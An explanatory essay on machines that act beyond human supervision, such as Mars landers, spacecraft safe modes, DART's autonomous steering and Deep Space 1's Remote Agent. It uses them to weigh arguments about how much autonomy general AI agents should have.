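# Autonomous systems that humans cannot supervise: space probes, undersea vehicles, cut-off robots and machine-speed defence

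## Three reasons a human may not supervise a machine

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Most, from warehouse robots to aircraft autopilots, work where somebody can watch them and step in, but some do not. A spacecraft descending to Mars has landed or crashed by the time Earth receives the signal that its descent has begun. A robot submarine deep under a floating ice shelf has no radio link to anyone. The equipment that protects a power line disconnects a short circuit before a person could react. Engineers have built machines like these for decades and have left a long record of how they prepared them and what went wrong.

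That record bears on the newer question of whether the need for some machines to act alone justifies building fully autonomous AI agents in general. An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a user, works out the steps and carries them out. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous ones in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. They found "no clear benefit" in building one, and many foreseeable harms from giving up human control. They thought systems that leave people some control offered a better balance of benefits and risks. Machines that already run with nobody in control are the obvious place to look for a benefit they may have missed.

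Supervision, in what follows, means a human's ability to observe a system and correct or stop it before its action takes effect. Someone who reads the log afterwards is investigating, which is useful but different. Supervision can be missing for three reasons:

- Impossible supervision: no human, however many the operator hires, can receive the information and respond before the deadline, given where people and links are.
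- Too-slow supervision: a link exists, but human perception and decision take longer than the event allows.
- Costly supervision: a human could supervise in time, but doing so takes more labour, money or delay than the operator wants to spend.

People ordinarily describe all of these cases as "a human can't supervise this", which hides a difference that matters a good deal for the argument about AI agents. An operator who can't supervise a machine at all has to leave it unsupervised or not use one in that place, while an operator for whom supervision is only costly also has the option of paying for it.

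### A timing test

Simple arithmetic separates the cases. Supervision works only if

detection time + round-trip time + human decision time < deadline

and if the link can carry what the human needs to see. Detection time is how long the sensors and software take to register that something is happening. Round-trip time is the time for a signal to reach the operator and for the reply to return. Human decision time covers noticing, understanding and choosing. The deadline is the moment after which no answer can change the outcome. Capacity enters the same sum, because a message of B bits on a link of R bits per second takes B/R seconds to send. A picture that needs an hour to send will miss a one-minute deadline however fast the signal travels.

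Supervision is impossible if the round trip and the sending time alone exceed the deadline, because even a person who decided instantly would be late. It is too slow if those two fit within the deadline but adding the time the human needs exceeds it. If all three fit and the operator still leaves the machine alone, the reason is cost.

Training cannot reduce human decision time below a certain minimum. A person waiting for a light to come on needs roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button after it does. Choosing between several buttons takes longer, and a driver who meets something unexpected often takes a second or more to brake. Working out an unfamiliar fault in a complicated machine can take minutes or weeks.

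### Delays in space and under water

Nothing carries a message faster than light, so distance sets a minimum delay in space that better radios cannot reduce.

| Place | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 4 to 22 minutes | about 8 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | about 33 to 54 minutes | about 65 to 108 minutes |
| Saturn | 67 to 85 minutes | 134 to 170 minutes |
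| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The ranges arise because the planets move around the Sun at different speeds. For Mars, the European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives a one-way delay of about 4 to 24 minutes, but *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, gives a maximum of about 22, calculated by dividing distance by the speed of light. The Jupiter figures follow from its distance from Earth, which varies between 588 and 968 million kilometres. The Saturn figures come from *Quick Facts*, a NASA sheet on the Cassini probe. Cassini burned up in Saturn's atmosphere in September 2017, about 83 minutes before its last signal reached Earth, according to NASA's *End of Mission Timeline*.

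Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the extreme case. On 18 November 2026 it reached 25.902 billion kilometres from Earth, the distance light travels in a day (NASA, *Mission Status*). Four days earlier, its controllers had noticed that it had stopped sending science and engineering data (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026). Its radio signal still arrived, but with nothing encoded in it. In *Light-day journey*, Foust (2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd: "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft".

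A long delay makes supervision impossible only when the deadline is shorter than the delay. Voyager 1 may well pass the timing test for this fault, even though a signal takes two days to get there and back. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that engineers encountered a similar fault in November 2023 and had the spacecraft working normally again by June 2024. The deadline was months away, so a delay of days did no harm.

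Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so long-range underwater links use sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than light. A sound signal takes about as long to reach a vehicle two kilometres from its ship as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon from Earth. At 30 kilometres, the round trip takes 40 seconds.

Sound also carries very little data. Links that reach tens of kilometres typically manage a few hundred bits per second, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* (AUVs are autonomous underwater vehicles, which have no cable or pilot). *A Review of Challanges in Efficient Underwater Acoustic Comminication* gives up to 48 kilobits per second for shorter links of about two kilometres. A small photograph of 100 kilobytes would take 17 seconds to send at that rate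 and about 44 minutes at 300 bits per second. Light beams carry far more data, but only over short ranges in clear water, according to IEEE's *Underwater communication*.

Acoustic links also drop out. Sound bends as its speed changes with depth, leaving shadow zones that no signal reaches, and clouds of bubbles near the surface block it. The review *Underwater acoustic communications* (2025) describes these links as combining the poor quality of a mobile radio link with the long delay of a satellite link.

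### Four machines against the clock

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. Its descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground took about seven minutes, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021) reported that a signal from the rover needed 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth. The round trip therefore took 22 minutes 44 seconds, more than three times as long as the descent. Humans could not supervise the landing, because even if they had needed no time to detect a problem and decide what to do, a command responding to a problem at the start of the descent would have arrived about 15 minutes after the rover reached the ground.

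Landings have also strained the capacity of the link. As the Curiosity rover descended to Mars in 2012, its direct signal to Earth consisted of 256 possible tones, each with an assigned meaning such as the opening of the parachute, an engineer told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). Each tone carried eight bits, enough to report a stage of the landing but far too little to show the ground below, so nobody could have steered by the tones even without a delay. Earth was also due to set behind the Martian horizon while the rover hung from its parachute, and from then on the engineers depended on an orbiter, Mars Odyssey, to relay the signal.

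Suppose a vehicle is 15 kilometres in from the edge of an ice shelf, moving at one metre per second, when its sonar detects a wall of ice 60 metres ahead. It will reach the wall in 60 seconds. Detection takes perhaps one second, the round trip by sound takes 20, and an alert operator might decide in ten. The total is 31 seconds, so the delay leaves time for supervision. But a picture would take 44 minutes to arrive, too late for an operator who needs one to decide. The link can deliver a line of numbers in time, giving the distance to the obstacle, depth and heading. These few hundred bits add about one second, and the operator could use them to order a stop, so limited supervision is possible. If the vehicle goes much farther in, or enters a shadow zone, nothing arrives and supervision becomes impossible. One dive can include both conditions, and the vehicle's designers cannot know in advance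 exactly where the change will come.

A short circuit on a high-voltage line allows much less time for a response. Protective equipment typically has to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second to protect the hardware and keep the wider grid stable. A fibre link can show an engineer in the control room everything they could want to see, with a delay of only a few thousandths of a second. But the engineer needs at least a fifth of a second to move a hand, even without having to decide which button to press. Human supervision is therefore too slow, and adding more engineers or placing one beside the line would not help.

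By contrast, a person has time to supervise an office agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. The network round trip takes a fraction of a second, a person can read a draft in 30 seconds, and the customer expects an answer within a day. At 500 drafts a day, checking would take a little over four hours. An employer who bought the agent to save that labour will not want to spend it on checking, and a competitor who skips the checks may answer faster. Those pressures are real, but they are reasons of cost, and the employer can move the deadline it set.

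### How design changes the answer

Some terms in the sum depend on where people put the operator, what link they build and how fast they run the process. Changing any of these choices can make supervision possible again.

A relay can restore a missing link. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals that pass too close to it. McBrayer and colleagues found that the interruption lasts about 3 days on average if the signal can pass within one degree of the Sun, 12 days if it must stay two degrees away and 67 days if it must stay ten degrees away. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit, well ahead of the planet or behind it, could send signals around the Sun. The detour would add about five minutes each way. Controllers could then supervise any decision that can wait an hour or so, but they still couldn't supervise a landing.

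A pilot can steer an underwater robot by hand through a fibre-optic cable, because the fibre carries live video and light crosses 15 kilometres of it in under a ten-thousandth of a second. But the robot can go only where the cable can follow without snagging.

Slowing the process down is often the easiest change. The vehicle under the ice could stop when its sonar showed an obstacle. The decision could then wait for as long as the battery lasted, instead of a minute, which would leave enough time to send even a photograph. An office agent can hold a refund in a queue until someone approves it. Some processes cannot be paused, such as a lander's descent or a short circuit.

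The operator can also move closer. Astronauts in orbit around Mars could control robots on the surface, and crews aboard the International Space Station have practised this by driving rovers on Earth. NASA's planners have studied a mission in which two of four astronauts stay in an orbit that takes five Martian days. At its farthest point, that orbit is a little over 110,000 kilometres from the planet, so a signal needs about 0.4 seconds each way. The round trip drops from as much as 44 minutes to less than one second, which is short enough for a person to guide a robot arm.

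Contact would still be intermittent. McBrayer and colleagues calculated how long a site on the ground stays in view of the orbiting ship. A site in the northern hemisphere was in view for an average of 7 hours 50 minutes at a stretch, with gaps of nearly 17 hours. The matching southern site was in view for an average of almost 15 hours, with gaps of about nine and a half. Their calculation was for radio contact between the two halves of a crew, but the same geometry would apply to a robot.

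Moving operators into Mars orbit would let them supervise a rover, but keeping people alive there costs vastly more than a rover does and puts them in danger. Supervision is therefore impossible only "given where people and links are", and that condition usually reflects an earlier decision about money or risk. The decision was often sensible, but it should still be clear when someone argues that a machine had to act alone.

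Another option is not to use the machine. It has to act alone only if people decide to use it, and that decision depends on what the task is worth and who suffers if the machine fails. Landing on Mars is optional, and a lost lander hurts its owners and the scientists who waited for its data. Refusing to use automatic protection on a power line would be a much harder choice, since people depend on the electricity.

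### Deciding each time, by exception or in advance

In the closest form of supervision, a person approves every action before it happens. This requires each action to pass the timing test and the person to have enough attention to judge it properly.

Supervision by exception requires less of people. The machine works by itself, and a human steps in only when something on an agreed list occurs. This works only if the link is open when the exception arises and the machine recognises it as one, and neither is guaranteed. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) list as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They also worry that a person whose only role is to approve actions will lose interest and start approving everything.

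When the link will be gone or the deadline too short for a human to respond, people can control a machine only through advance authorisation, which means deciding its goals, limits and permitted actions beforehand. The controllers of Mars Express, a European orbiter, load its commands ahead of time because, as ESA explains, a great deal can happen at Mars in the half hour that a question and answer may take. Engineers also had to store every landing command for Perseverance in advance.

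Advance authorisation can be tight or loose. The tightest form is a list of timed commands. A looser form sets the conditions for each prepared response, so that a parachute opens at a measured speed rather than at a set time. In the loosest form, people give a goal and some prohibitions and leave the method open. The looser the authorisation, the more the outcome depends on whether the people who wrote it foresaw the situations the machine would meet. For a landing, engineers can study the atmosphere and the ground for years and list most of what might happen. There is no such list for an agent meant to handle any office task, and much of the agent's appeal is that it doesn't need one.

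One machine may work under several of these arrangements. A Mars lander's controllers can correct its course from Earth during the months of cruise, but they cannot intervene during the seven-minute landing.

### How long alone, and how many kinds of action

People use the word "autonomy" both for how long a system acts alone and for how many kinds of things it may do, and the two need not go together. Exchanging a question and answer with Voyager 1 takes at least two days, yet the probe can do only the few things its builders equipped it to do. An office agent whose user looks in every ten minutes may, between checks, browse the web, write and run a program, send messages and spend money, so it can surprise its owner in many more ways than Voyager 1 can.

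Feng and colleagues similarly separate autonomy, the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without its user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency grows with the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this separation and adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A lander cannot recover a parachute it has cut away, whether software or a human controller gave the order.

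The distinction also shows why the Mars landers' success does not directly refute Mitchell and colleagues. On their five-step scale, people decide which functions exist at every level except the last, where the system creates and runs new code. A lander that runs only the code its engineers wrote does not reach that level, even though nobody on Earth can intervene during the descent. An argument from landers to general-purpose agents would also have to show that what holds for a system acting alone for a while holds for one acting alone without a fixed list of tasks.

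Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote control of undersea machines. The car industry's levels of driving automation came later. Some recent scales for AI tie autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, notes that Morris and colleagues expected higher levels of autonomy as systems become more general.

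Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make for a given set of abilities, and they define five levels by the role left to the user:

- Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
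- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step.
- Observer: the user can read a log of the agent's activity and can switch it off, and has no other influence.

The scale works well for its intended setting, a computer that the user and the agent share. Feng and colleagues keep that setting the same at every level, so the scale doesn't account for deadlines or delays. An approver who is 22 minutes away cannot approve a step in a seven-minute landing. Even an observer, on this scale, has an up-to-date log and a working switch. Perseverance's controllers received their log more than 11 minutes late and had no switch that could have acted before touchdown. The lander therefore left its controllers a smaller role than the scale's highest level does, although its range of actions was much narrower than an ordinary office assistant's.

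They also don't mention lack of time among their reasons for building observer-level agents. Their two reasons are that a user's intervention might make the result worse, for instance where the material is too complex for people to follow, and that the agent might run in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. Neither reason covers a machine whose users would intervene if they could.

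Their proposal for certificates comes closer to the problem. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. Their example of a changed environment is a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Losing a communications link would be a larger change, and a vehicle under the ice can lose its link several times in one dive.

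## Mars landings and spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft controllers have long had two ways to let a machine act without them. They can store a sequence of commands in advance, as they do for landings. They can also program a fault response that interrupts the spacecraft's normal work and keeps it out of danger until people on Earth find out what went wrong. A fault response is enough during the quiet months and years of a mission, when the spacecraft can usually wait for instructions.

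### Perseverance's descent

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built Perseverance and ran its landing on 18 February 2021. The table shows the landing plan from JPL's *Mars 2020 Landing Press Kit*, so its figures are expected values.

| Stage | When or where | What the computer settled |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Top of the atmosphere, at 19,500 km/h | How to tilt the capsule to steer it |
| Parachute | About 240 seconds after entry, 11 km up | The moment to open it |
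| Radar | From 7 to 8 km up, after the heat shield drops | Height and speed |
| Map matching | 4.2 to 2.2 km up | Position over the crater |
| Choice of landing point | About 2.1 km up, as the parachute is cut away | The safest point within reach |
| Powered descent | 2.1 km to 20 m up | The thrust of eight engines |
| Lowering on cords | The last 20 m | The moment to cut the cords |

During entry, small thrusters turned the capsule so that the air lifted it in a chosen direction, which let the computer correct for air that was thicker or thinner than forecast. Software called Range Trigger calculated the remaining distance to the target. It would open the parachute early if the capsule was about to overshoot and late if it was about to fall short. This method let engineers plan for a landing zone a tenth the area of the Curiosity rover's in 2012.

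Radar gives height and speed but not location, and the computer's estimate of the rover's position could still be wrong by as much as 3.2 kilometres. The Lander Vision System, a camera and a separate image-processing computer, had ten seconds to find the position to within 40 metres. According to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021), it first took three pictures in five seconds and compared a few large patches of each with a stored map to get a rough position. It then took about one picture a second and compared up to 150 small patches of each with the map, discarding matches that disagreed with the rest. Motion sensors tracked the rover's movement between pictures.

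The US Geological Survey assembled Perseverance's landing map, *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation Context Camera Orthorectified Image Mosaic*, from orbiter photographs at about six metres per pixel. Engineers marked cliffs, dunes and rocks on a more detailed USGS map, *Mars 2020 Terrain Relative Navigation HiRISE DTM Mosaic* (2020), and stored the resulting hazard map on board. During the descent, the main computer picked the safest target the rover could reach with its remaining fuel, moving the landing point by at most 600 metres. The software worked out where the rover was and looked up which ground people had marked as safe. It could not recognise rocks itself, so it would have missed any that were not on the hazard map.

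Johnson also lists the vision system's operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The spacecraft had to be falling at between 60 and 115 metres per second and tilted by less than 45 degrees, and the Sun had to be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon. The engineers could meet the last condition years ahead because they chose the hour of arrival. If the vision system failed, the older landing system could still bring the rover down but could not steer it around hazards.

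Perseverance landed five metres from the point its computer had chosen, against a requirement of 60 metres, according to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022). *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) gives a forecast of 33 metres, made just before the landing. The result means that position-finding and steering both worked far inside their limits. However, a single landing can't establish the typical error, and the distance doesn't measure how good the target was.

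JPL had built up to this gradually. The two rovers that landed in 2004 used pictures taken during descent to estimate their motion, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). Engineers later ran the map-matching software on data from a sounding rocket, a small rocket that makes a short trip into space, and then tried it aboard a rocket that takes off and lands vertically.

### How fault protection buys time

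Outside of landings, much of the work of a spacecraft's computer is checking for faults. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual arrangement, in which software called a monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage or a temperature, with a threshold. Many monitors start a response only after a set number of consecutive readings have crossed the threshold, so that one bad reading doesn't shut anything down.

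Where they can, engineers order the responses by severity so that the computer tries the mildest first. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's practice, requires two independent detections to agree before the computer starts a response that would do real harm in a false alarm, such as cutting the radio link or permanently switching to spare hardware.

Safe mode is a spacecraft's general-purpose response to a fault. The computer cancels the stored command sequence, switches off inessential equipment and turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits. It also changes to a wide-beam antenna, which needs little aiming, and transmits to Earth. Solar-powered craft turn their panels to the Sun. Cassini, which ran on nuclear power, could point its main antenna at the Sun instead, because Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun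 as seen from Saturn.

Under JPL's guide, engineers put a fault response on board only if controllers could not feasibly or practically respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. The spacecraft must typically be able to stay in its safe state for two weeks. People on the ground always diagnose the fault.

Some of the faults that computers handle leave no time for a human to respond. Morgan's example is a valve on Cassini that fails to close, causing pressure to climb in the fuel tanks. It could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning reading arrived on Earth, more than an hour later. Other faults would leave time if somebody were watching, but Morgan calls continuous watching impractical because antenna time and round-the-clock control room staff are expensive. Fault protection therefore covers both impossible and costly supervision, and engineers build the same systems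 for each.

One of Cassini's fault responses served only to restore human control. A timer counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the computer responded as if the spacecraft's radio had failed. It entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for controllers to get through. Then it swapped one piece of radio equipment after another, waiting five to seven hours after each change, and kept cycling until it received a command.

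Safe mode can itself fail. A NASA software handbook cites the loss of the Lewis satellite, which investigators traced to a flawed safe mode in its pointing system. The operations team relied on that unproven mode and did not watch the satellite closely enough in its first days. The handbook also records that a solar flare could have corrupted several identical copies of files aboard Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter at once, so the duplicates were a weak defence against flares. If the orbiter had needed those files to enter safe mode while it was dipping into the atmosphere to slow down, it could have been lost.

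### When the spacecraft cannot wait

Safe mode works only if the spacecraft can wait for days without harm. A lander at the top of the Martian atmosphere cannot, because it will hit the ground a few minutes later even if its computer cancels the sequence and switches off inessential equipment. A probe entering orbit around a planet cannot wait either, because it must fire its engine at the right time to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to hold it. If it stops to wait for instructions, it flies past, usually with too little fuel to come back.

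Engineers call operations such as Mars landings critical events. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines these as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, and adds that they matter most where a step is irreversible. During a critical event, JPL's rules reverse the usual priorities and put finishing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

Controllers may disable monitors whose false alarms could interrupt the sequence. Morgan explains that if a fault does interrupt it, the sequence pauses until the fault response finishes and then continues, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled until people restart it. A spacecraft with several computers can ignore a failed one, but a spacecraft with only one may have to reboot during the event, so its designers must leave enough time for a restart.

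All this increases the chance of damage from a fault that safe mode might have contained. The added risk is justified only because stopping would certainly lose all or most of the mission.

### New Horizons before Pluto

NASA's New Horizons probe used both policies within two weeks. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, controllers lost its signal. Two days later, the project's leaders explained that the main computer had become overloaded while compressing stored data and writing the flyby commands to memory at the same time (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). The fault protection software switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft in safe mode. Controllers knew that the backup would need about an hour to start transmitting, and they regained the signal within 90 minutes of losing it.

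NASA traced the overload to a timing flaw in the command sequence operators had sent, and found no fault in the spacecraft's hardware or software. JPL's guide doesn't require fault protection to guard against operator errors, which are too varied to list, but in this case the spacecraft limited the effects of one by responding to a symptom, the overloaded processor.

The team stopped observing until 7 July to concentrate on recovery and on loading the flyby commands. It therefore missed 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. The Space Review reported that the lead scientist, Alan Stern, put the loss at far less than one per cent when weighted by scientific value, because the probe was still more than ten million kilometres from Pluto.

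A similar pause at closest approach would have ruined the mission. CBS News gave the one-way signal time as four hours and 25 minutes and the probe's speed as more than 31,000 miles (50,000 kilometres) per hour. In the time it took to send a signal to Earth and receive a reply, the probe would have travelled about 440,000 kilometres, more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. Engineers therefore disabled safe mode for the flyby. After a fault, the computer would restart or switch to the backup, signal Earth, and resume the planned observations. Recovery would take about seven minutes, so planners scheduled every top-priority observation twice, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil both. The flyby went ahead on 14 July as planned.

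### Repairing Voyager 1

Human diagnosis can work over a far longer delay if the spacecraft is stable. Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, although it still received commands and otherwise worked normally. Engineers suspected the computer that packages its data for transmission. EEJournal reports that on 1 March 2024 they sent a command meant to make that computer run a different part of its program. The reply arrived on 3 March, and part of it looked different from the rest. An engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of antennas, decoded that part and found that it was a copy of the computer's entire memory.

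The copy showed that about three per cent of the memory was corrupt, and NASA (2024) confirmed that this had made the data unreadable. The engineers blamed a single failed chip. They could not replace it, so they wrote commands to move some of the code it had held to another part of the memory. JPL's *Voyager Team Celebrates Engineering Data Return* dates those commands to 18 April. A signal took 22.5 hours each way, so the team had to wait until 20 April to see the first readable engineering data in five months.

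In the 158 days between the failure and that reply, the team had time for at most about 84 consecutive exchanges with the spacecraft. The signal delay slowed the repair but did not affect its hardest step, in which someone had to recognise that a stretch of apparent nonsense was useful evidence.

### DART's last four hours

NASA's DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 to test whether a collision could change an asteroid's orbit. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. DART approached at more than six kilometres per second and could not distinguish the two asteroids until late, so software called SMART Nav steered it during the final stage.

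Rehm, in *SMART Nav*, describes a cycle that ran about once a second. The software found the patches of light in the camera's picture, marked the centre of each and selected the smaller asteroid. It then predicted whether the spacecraft would hit it, and decided whether a correction was worth the fuel. Daly, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, give the timings:

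| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 hours 5 minutes | SMART Nav takes over navigation |
| 73 minutes | It first detects Dimorphos |
| 50 minutes | It begins steering towards Dimorphos |
| 2.5 minutes | It stops steering, so that the last pictures are sharp |

DART struck within about 25 metres of the asteroid's centre.

Light delay alone did not rule out human control for most of this time. Rehm gives the round trip as a minute and a half, and the team could take back control until half an hour before impact, so until then people were supervising by exception. The weak thrusters were a tighter limit than the signal delay. They could accelerate the craft at only a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, so half an hour of continuous firing would shift it sideways by about 1.6 kilometres, and five minutes by less than 50 metres. A correction had to be early and accurate, and an operator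 working from pictures already out of date would have struggled to make one.

The engineers prepared by simulating the final four hours between 10,000 and 20,000 times. Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so they tested shapes such as spheres, dog bones and a rubber duck. Early versions of the software often missed. In some runs a shadow seemed to split Didymos in two and the software singled out the wrong patch of light, so the engineers changed the algorithms. In *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*, Chen, Jensenius and colleagues later compared the flight with the simulations. During the flight, DART fired no steering manoeuvre until the software had locked on to Dimorphos. The engineers had seen this behaviour before launch, but in only about 14 per cent of the simulated runs.

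### The limits of the list

Michelle Chen, who led the SMART Nav team, contrasted the software with most spacecraft autonomy, in which a given sensor reading leads to a prescribed action. SMART Nav had more freedom, since nobody had specified in advance when or for how long the thrusters would fire. But all it could do was steer the spacecraft to hit Dimorphos. Chen told Rehm that there was no Plan B if it missed. The software could not have decided to use the remaining fuel to photograph Didymos.

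Perseverance's computer could move the landing point by a few hundred metres, but it could not postpone the landing or judge that another part of Mars was more interesting. When New Horizons entered safe mode, people decided which observations to sacrifice. None of Voyager 1's onboard responses included moving its code, which was possible only because engineers on Earth thought of it and the computer could accept new instructions. JPL's guide recommends keeping fault protection software in rewritable memory where possible, which lets controllers add responses later.

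Engineers are trying to widen these limits. JPL researchers have simulated a pointing system that diagnoses its own failed parts and keeps control with those that still work, instead of stopping at the first serious fault. The software still chooses among components and operating modes that its designers supplied. In navigation, a NASA study found that no spacecraft had yet demonstrated autonomy across more than one phase of a mission.

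## Onboard planning from Deep Space 1 to the Mars rovers

The software that landed Perseverance and steered DART could adjust how the spacecraft carried out a task, but people had fixed the task and the order of its main steps. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent choose the steps as well. Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. It controlled the probe for 29 hours and then for another six later that week, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

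### From a goal to a plan to a repair

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but they sent Remote Agent two goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives these as spending an hour a day working out the probe's position and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs carried out these goals.

The planner worked from a model of the spacecraft, a set of general statements about what each activity requires. To work out its position, Deep Space 1 needed pictures of asteroids whose orbits astronomers already knew. The planner therefore got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and added a task for photographing them. Under the model, the camera had to point at an asteroid while photographing it, so the planner added a turn if the probe was facing the wrong way. No one on Earth had written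 that sequence of turning and photographing for that day. If the planner ran into a conflict, it went back and tried a different choice.

The executive carried out the plan. It broke the task "take navigation pictures" into individual camera commands and sent them one at a time, checking throughout that the camera stayed on. If the camera shut off, the executive would try to turn it on again.

Livingstone, the third program, diagnosed faults. Its model listed the states that each part could be in, such as on, off or stuck, and what the sensors should read in each. Livingstone tracked the executive's commands and looked for a combination of states that agreed with all the readings. If the executive orders the camera off and a sensor still reports that it is on, either the switch is stuck or the sensor is wrong. If the camera is also still drawing power, a faulty sensor cannot explain both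 readings, so a stuck switch is the better diagnosis. This method lets engineers describe the parts once, without writing a separate rule for every fault.

Livingstone then searched for a repair that would let the plan continue. If none existed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe, idle state and requested a new plan.

### Two runs in May 1999

The team simulated four faults, which looked real to Remote Agent.

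| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | New plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reset the unit |
| Faulty sensor | Blamed the sensor, not the device it was measuring |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to another set of thrusters |

Handling the first fault required all three programs. The plan called for switching the camera off after the pictures, but the switch did not respond and no repair was available, so the planner wrote a second plan that left the camera on.

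The experiment was shorter than its designers wanted. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes an original schedule of a cautious 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. Mission managers needed the probe on course for an asteroid in July, so the team cut the six-day trial to two days. An unrelated fault then put the spacecraft into safe mode on 6 May and used up a week, and the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

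A single command, from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection, would shut Remote Agent down. The team watched around the clock but lost contact whenever the probe turned to photograph asteroids. For most of the experiment, then, people were supervising by exception.

Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 just after 11 a.m. on 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had failed to shut off the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had frozen, but the probe was in no apparent danger. Engineers used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to collect information, and then stopped the experiment with about 70 per cent of its objectives met.

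By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two tasks inside the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition that programmers call a deadlock. It arose in four steps:

1. The first task checked a counter to see whether any new event had occurred. None had, so it prepared to sleep until one did.
2. Before it was asleep, the second task signalled an event.
3. The first task had already made its check, so it went to sleep and missed the signal.
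4. The second task waited for a reply that only the first could send.

The error could appear only if the signal arrived in the tiny gap between the check and the sleep. Programmers can prevent such errors by ensuring that nothing else can run between the two actions.

The engineers wrote a correction, but the mission's managers refused to send it because there had been too little time to test it. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in a short run and instead approved a six-hour scenario, which the team designed and tested overnight. The scenario ran on 21 May and met the remaining objectives.

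The experiment met "100 per cent of objectives" despite an error in the second run. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up, but from then on its record of the spacecraft's condition was wrong. Nayak and colleagues write that this situation lay outside the experiment's scope. Fortunately, the mismatch proved harmless, and Remote Agent carried out the rest of the scenario.

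### Why the flaw flew

Computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error in Remote Agent two years before the flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of the executive in April and May 1997 with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker works through every order in which the tasks in a simplified version of a program could interrupt one another, whereas an ordinary test runs the program once, with whatever timing happens to occur.

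The team spent 12 person-weeks simplifying the program from about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. SPIN then searched a version of the model in at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors, four of them caused by tasks interrupting each other in unexpected ways. In one, a task checked for new events, found none, and went to sleep just as an event arrived.

The developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed these errors. The deadlock in flight supports this, since JPL reports that the team had run the software about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it. Those runs were not a fair sample of flight conditions, because the order in which tasks run depends on small details of the computer and its other software, which differed aboard the probe. If they had been a fair sample, 3,000 clean runs would have put the chance of failure below about one in a thousand.

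The flaw still reached flight because the 1997 study was a trial of the method, and the group was neither assigned nor staffed to check the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had finished, repeating a mistake that their colleagues had already found elsewhere in the same program.

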